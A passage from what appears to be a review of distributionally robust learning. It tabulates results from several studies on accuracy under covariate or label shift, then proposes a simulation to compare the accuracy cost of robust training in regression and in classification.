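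| Liu and colleagues, 15% shifted in training | Covariates and response function, or labels | 11% lower | 2.3 points higher |
| Belbasi and colleagues, ridge baseline | None | Unchanged (median) | 0.6 points higher |
| Wang and colleagues | None | Not tested | Lower |
| Wang and colleagues | Three covariates | Not tested | Higher |
| Justin and colleagues | None | Not tested | 5 to 10 points lower |
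| Justin and colleagues | Most covariates, at random | Not tested | Up to 4.85 points higher on average |

Without a shift between training and test data, robust training improved accuracy when the baseline was overfitted or poorly fitted. It reduced accuracy when the baseline was already well regularized and the budget was large enough to have an effect. Belbasi and colleagues' results fall in between, because cross-validation could choose a radius near zero whenever a larger one did not help.

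These experiments do not establish whether robust learning reduces accuracy more in regression or in classification, because none of them perturbs all covariates in both tasks under one protocol. Liu and colleagues use the same covariates and network design for both tasks, but they shift the covariates only in regression and reverse the labels in classification. Belbasi and colleagues treat both tasks alike, but they use different data sets for each and do not shift the test data. The regret simulations described earlier cover only regression, and the tree and credit-scoring experiments cover only classification.

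Researchers could make that comparison with only a few changes to Liu and colleagues' simulation. They would perturb all ten covariates by the same rule in both tasks and keep each record's original response or label. They would also tune an ordinary penalty for ERM and report performance on unperturbed data and in the worst case at a series of fixed radii, rather than at one chosen by cross-validation. With enough data, they could also test the prediction that at small radii and p = 2, the accuracy cost grows with the square of the radius for squared loss, but roughly with the 4/3 power of the radius for a classifier trained directly on 0-1 loss.
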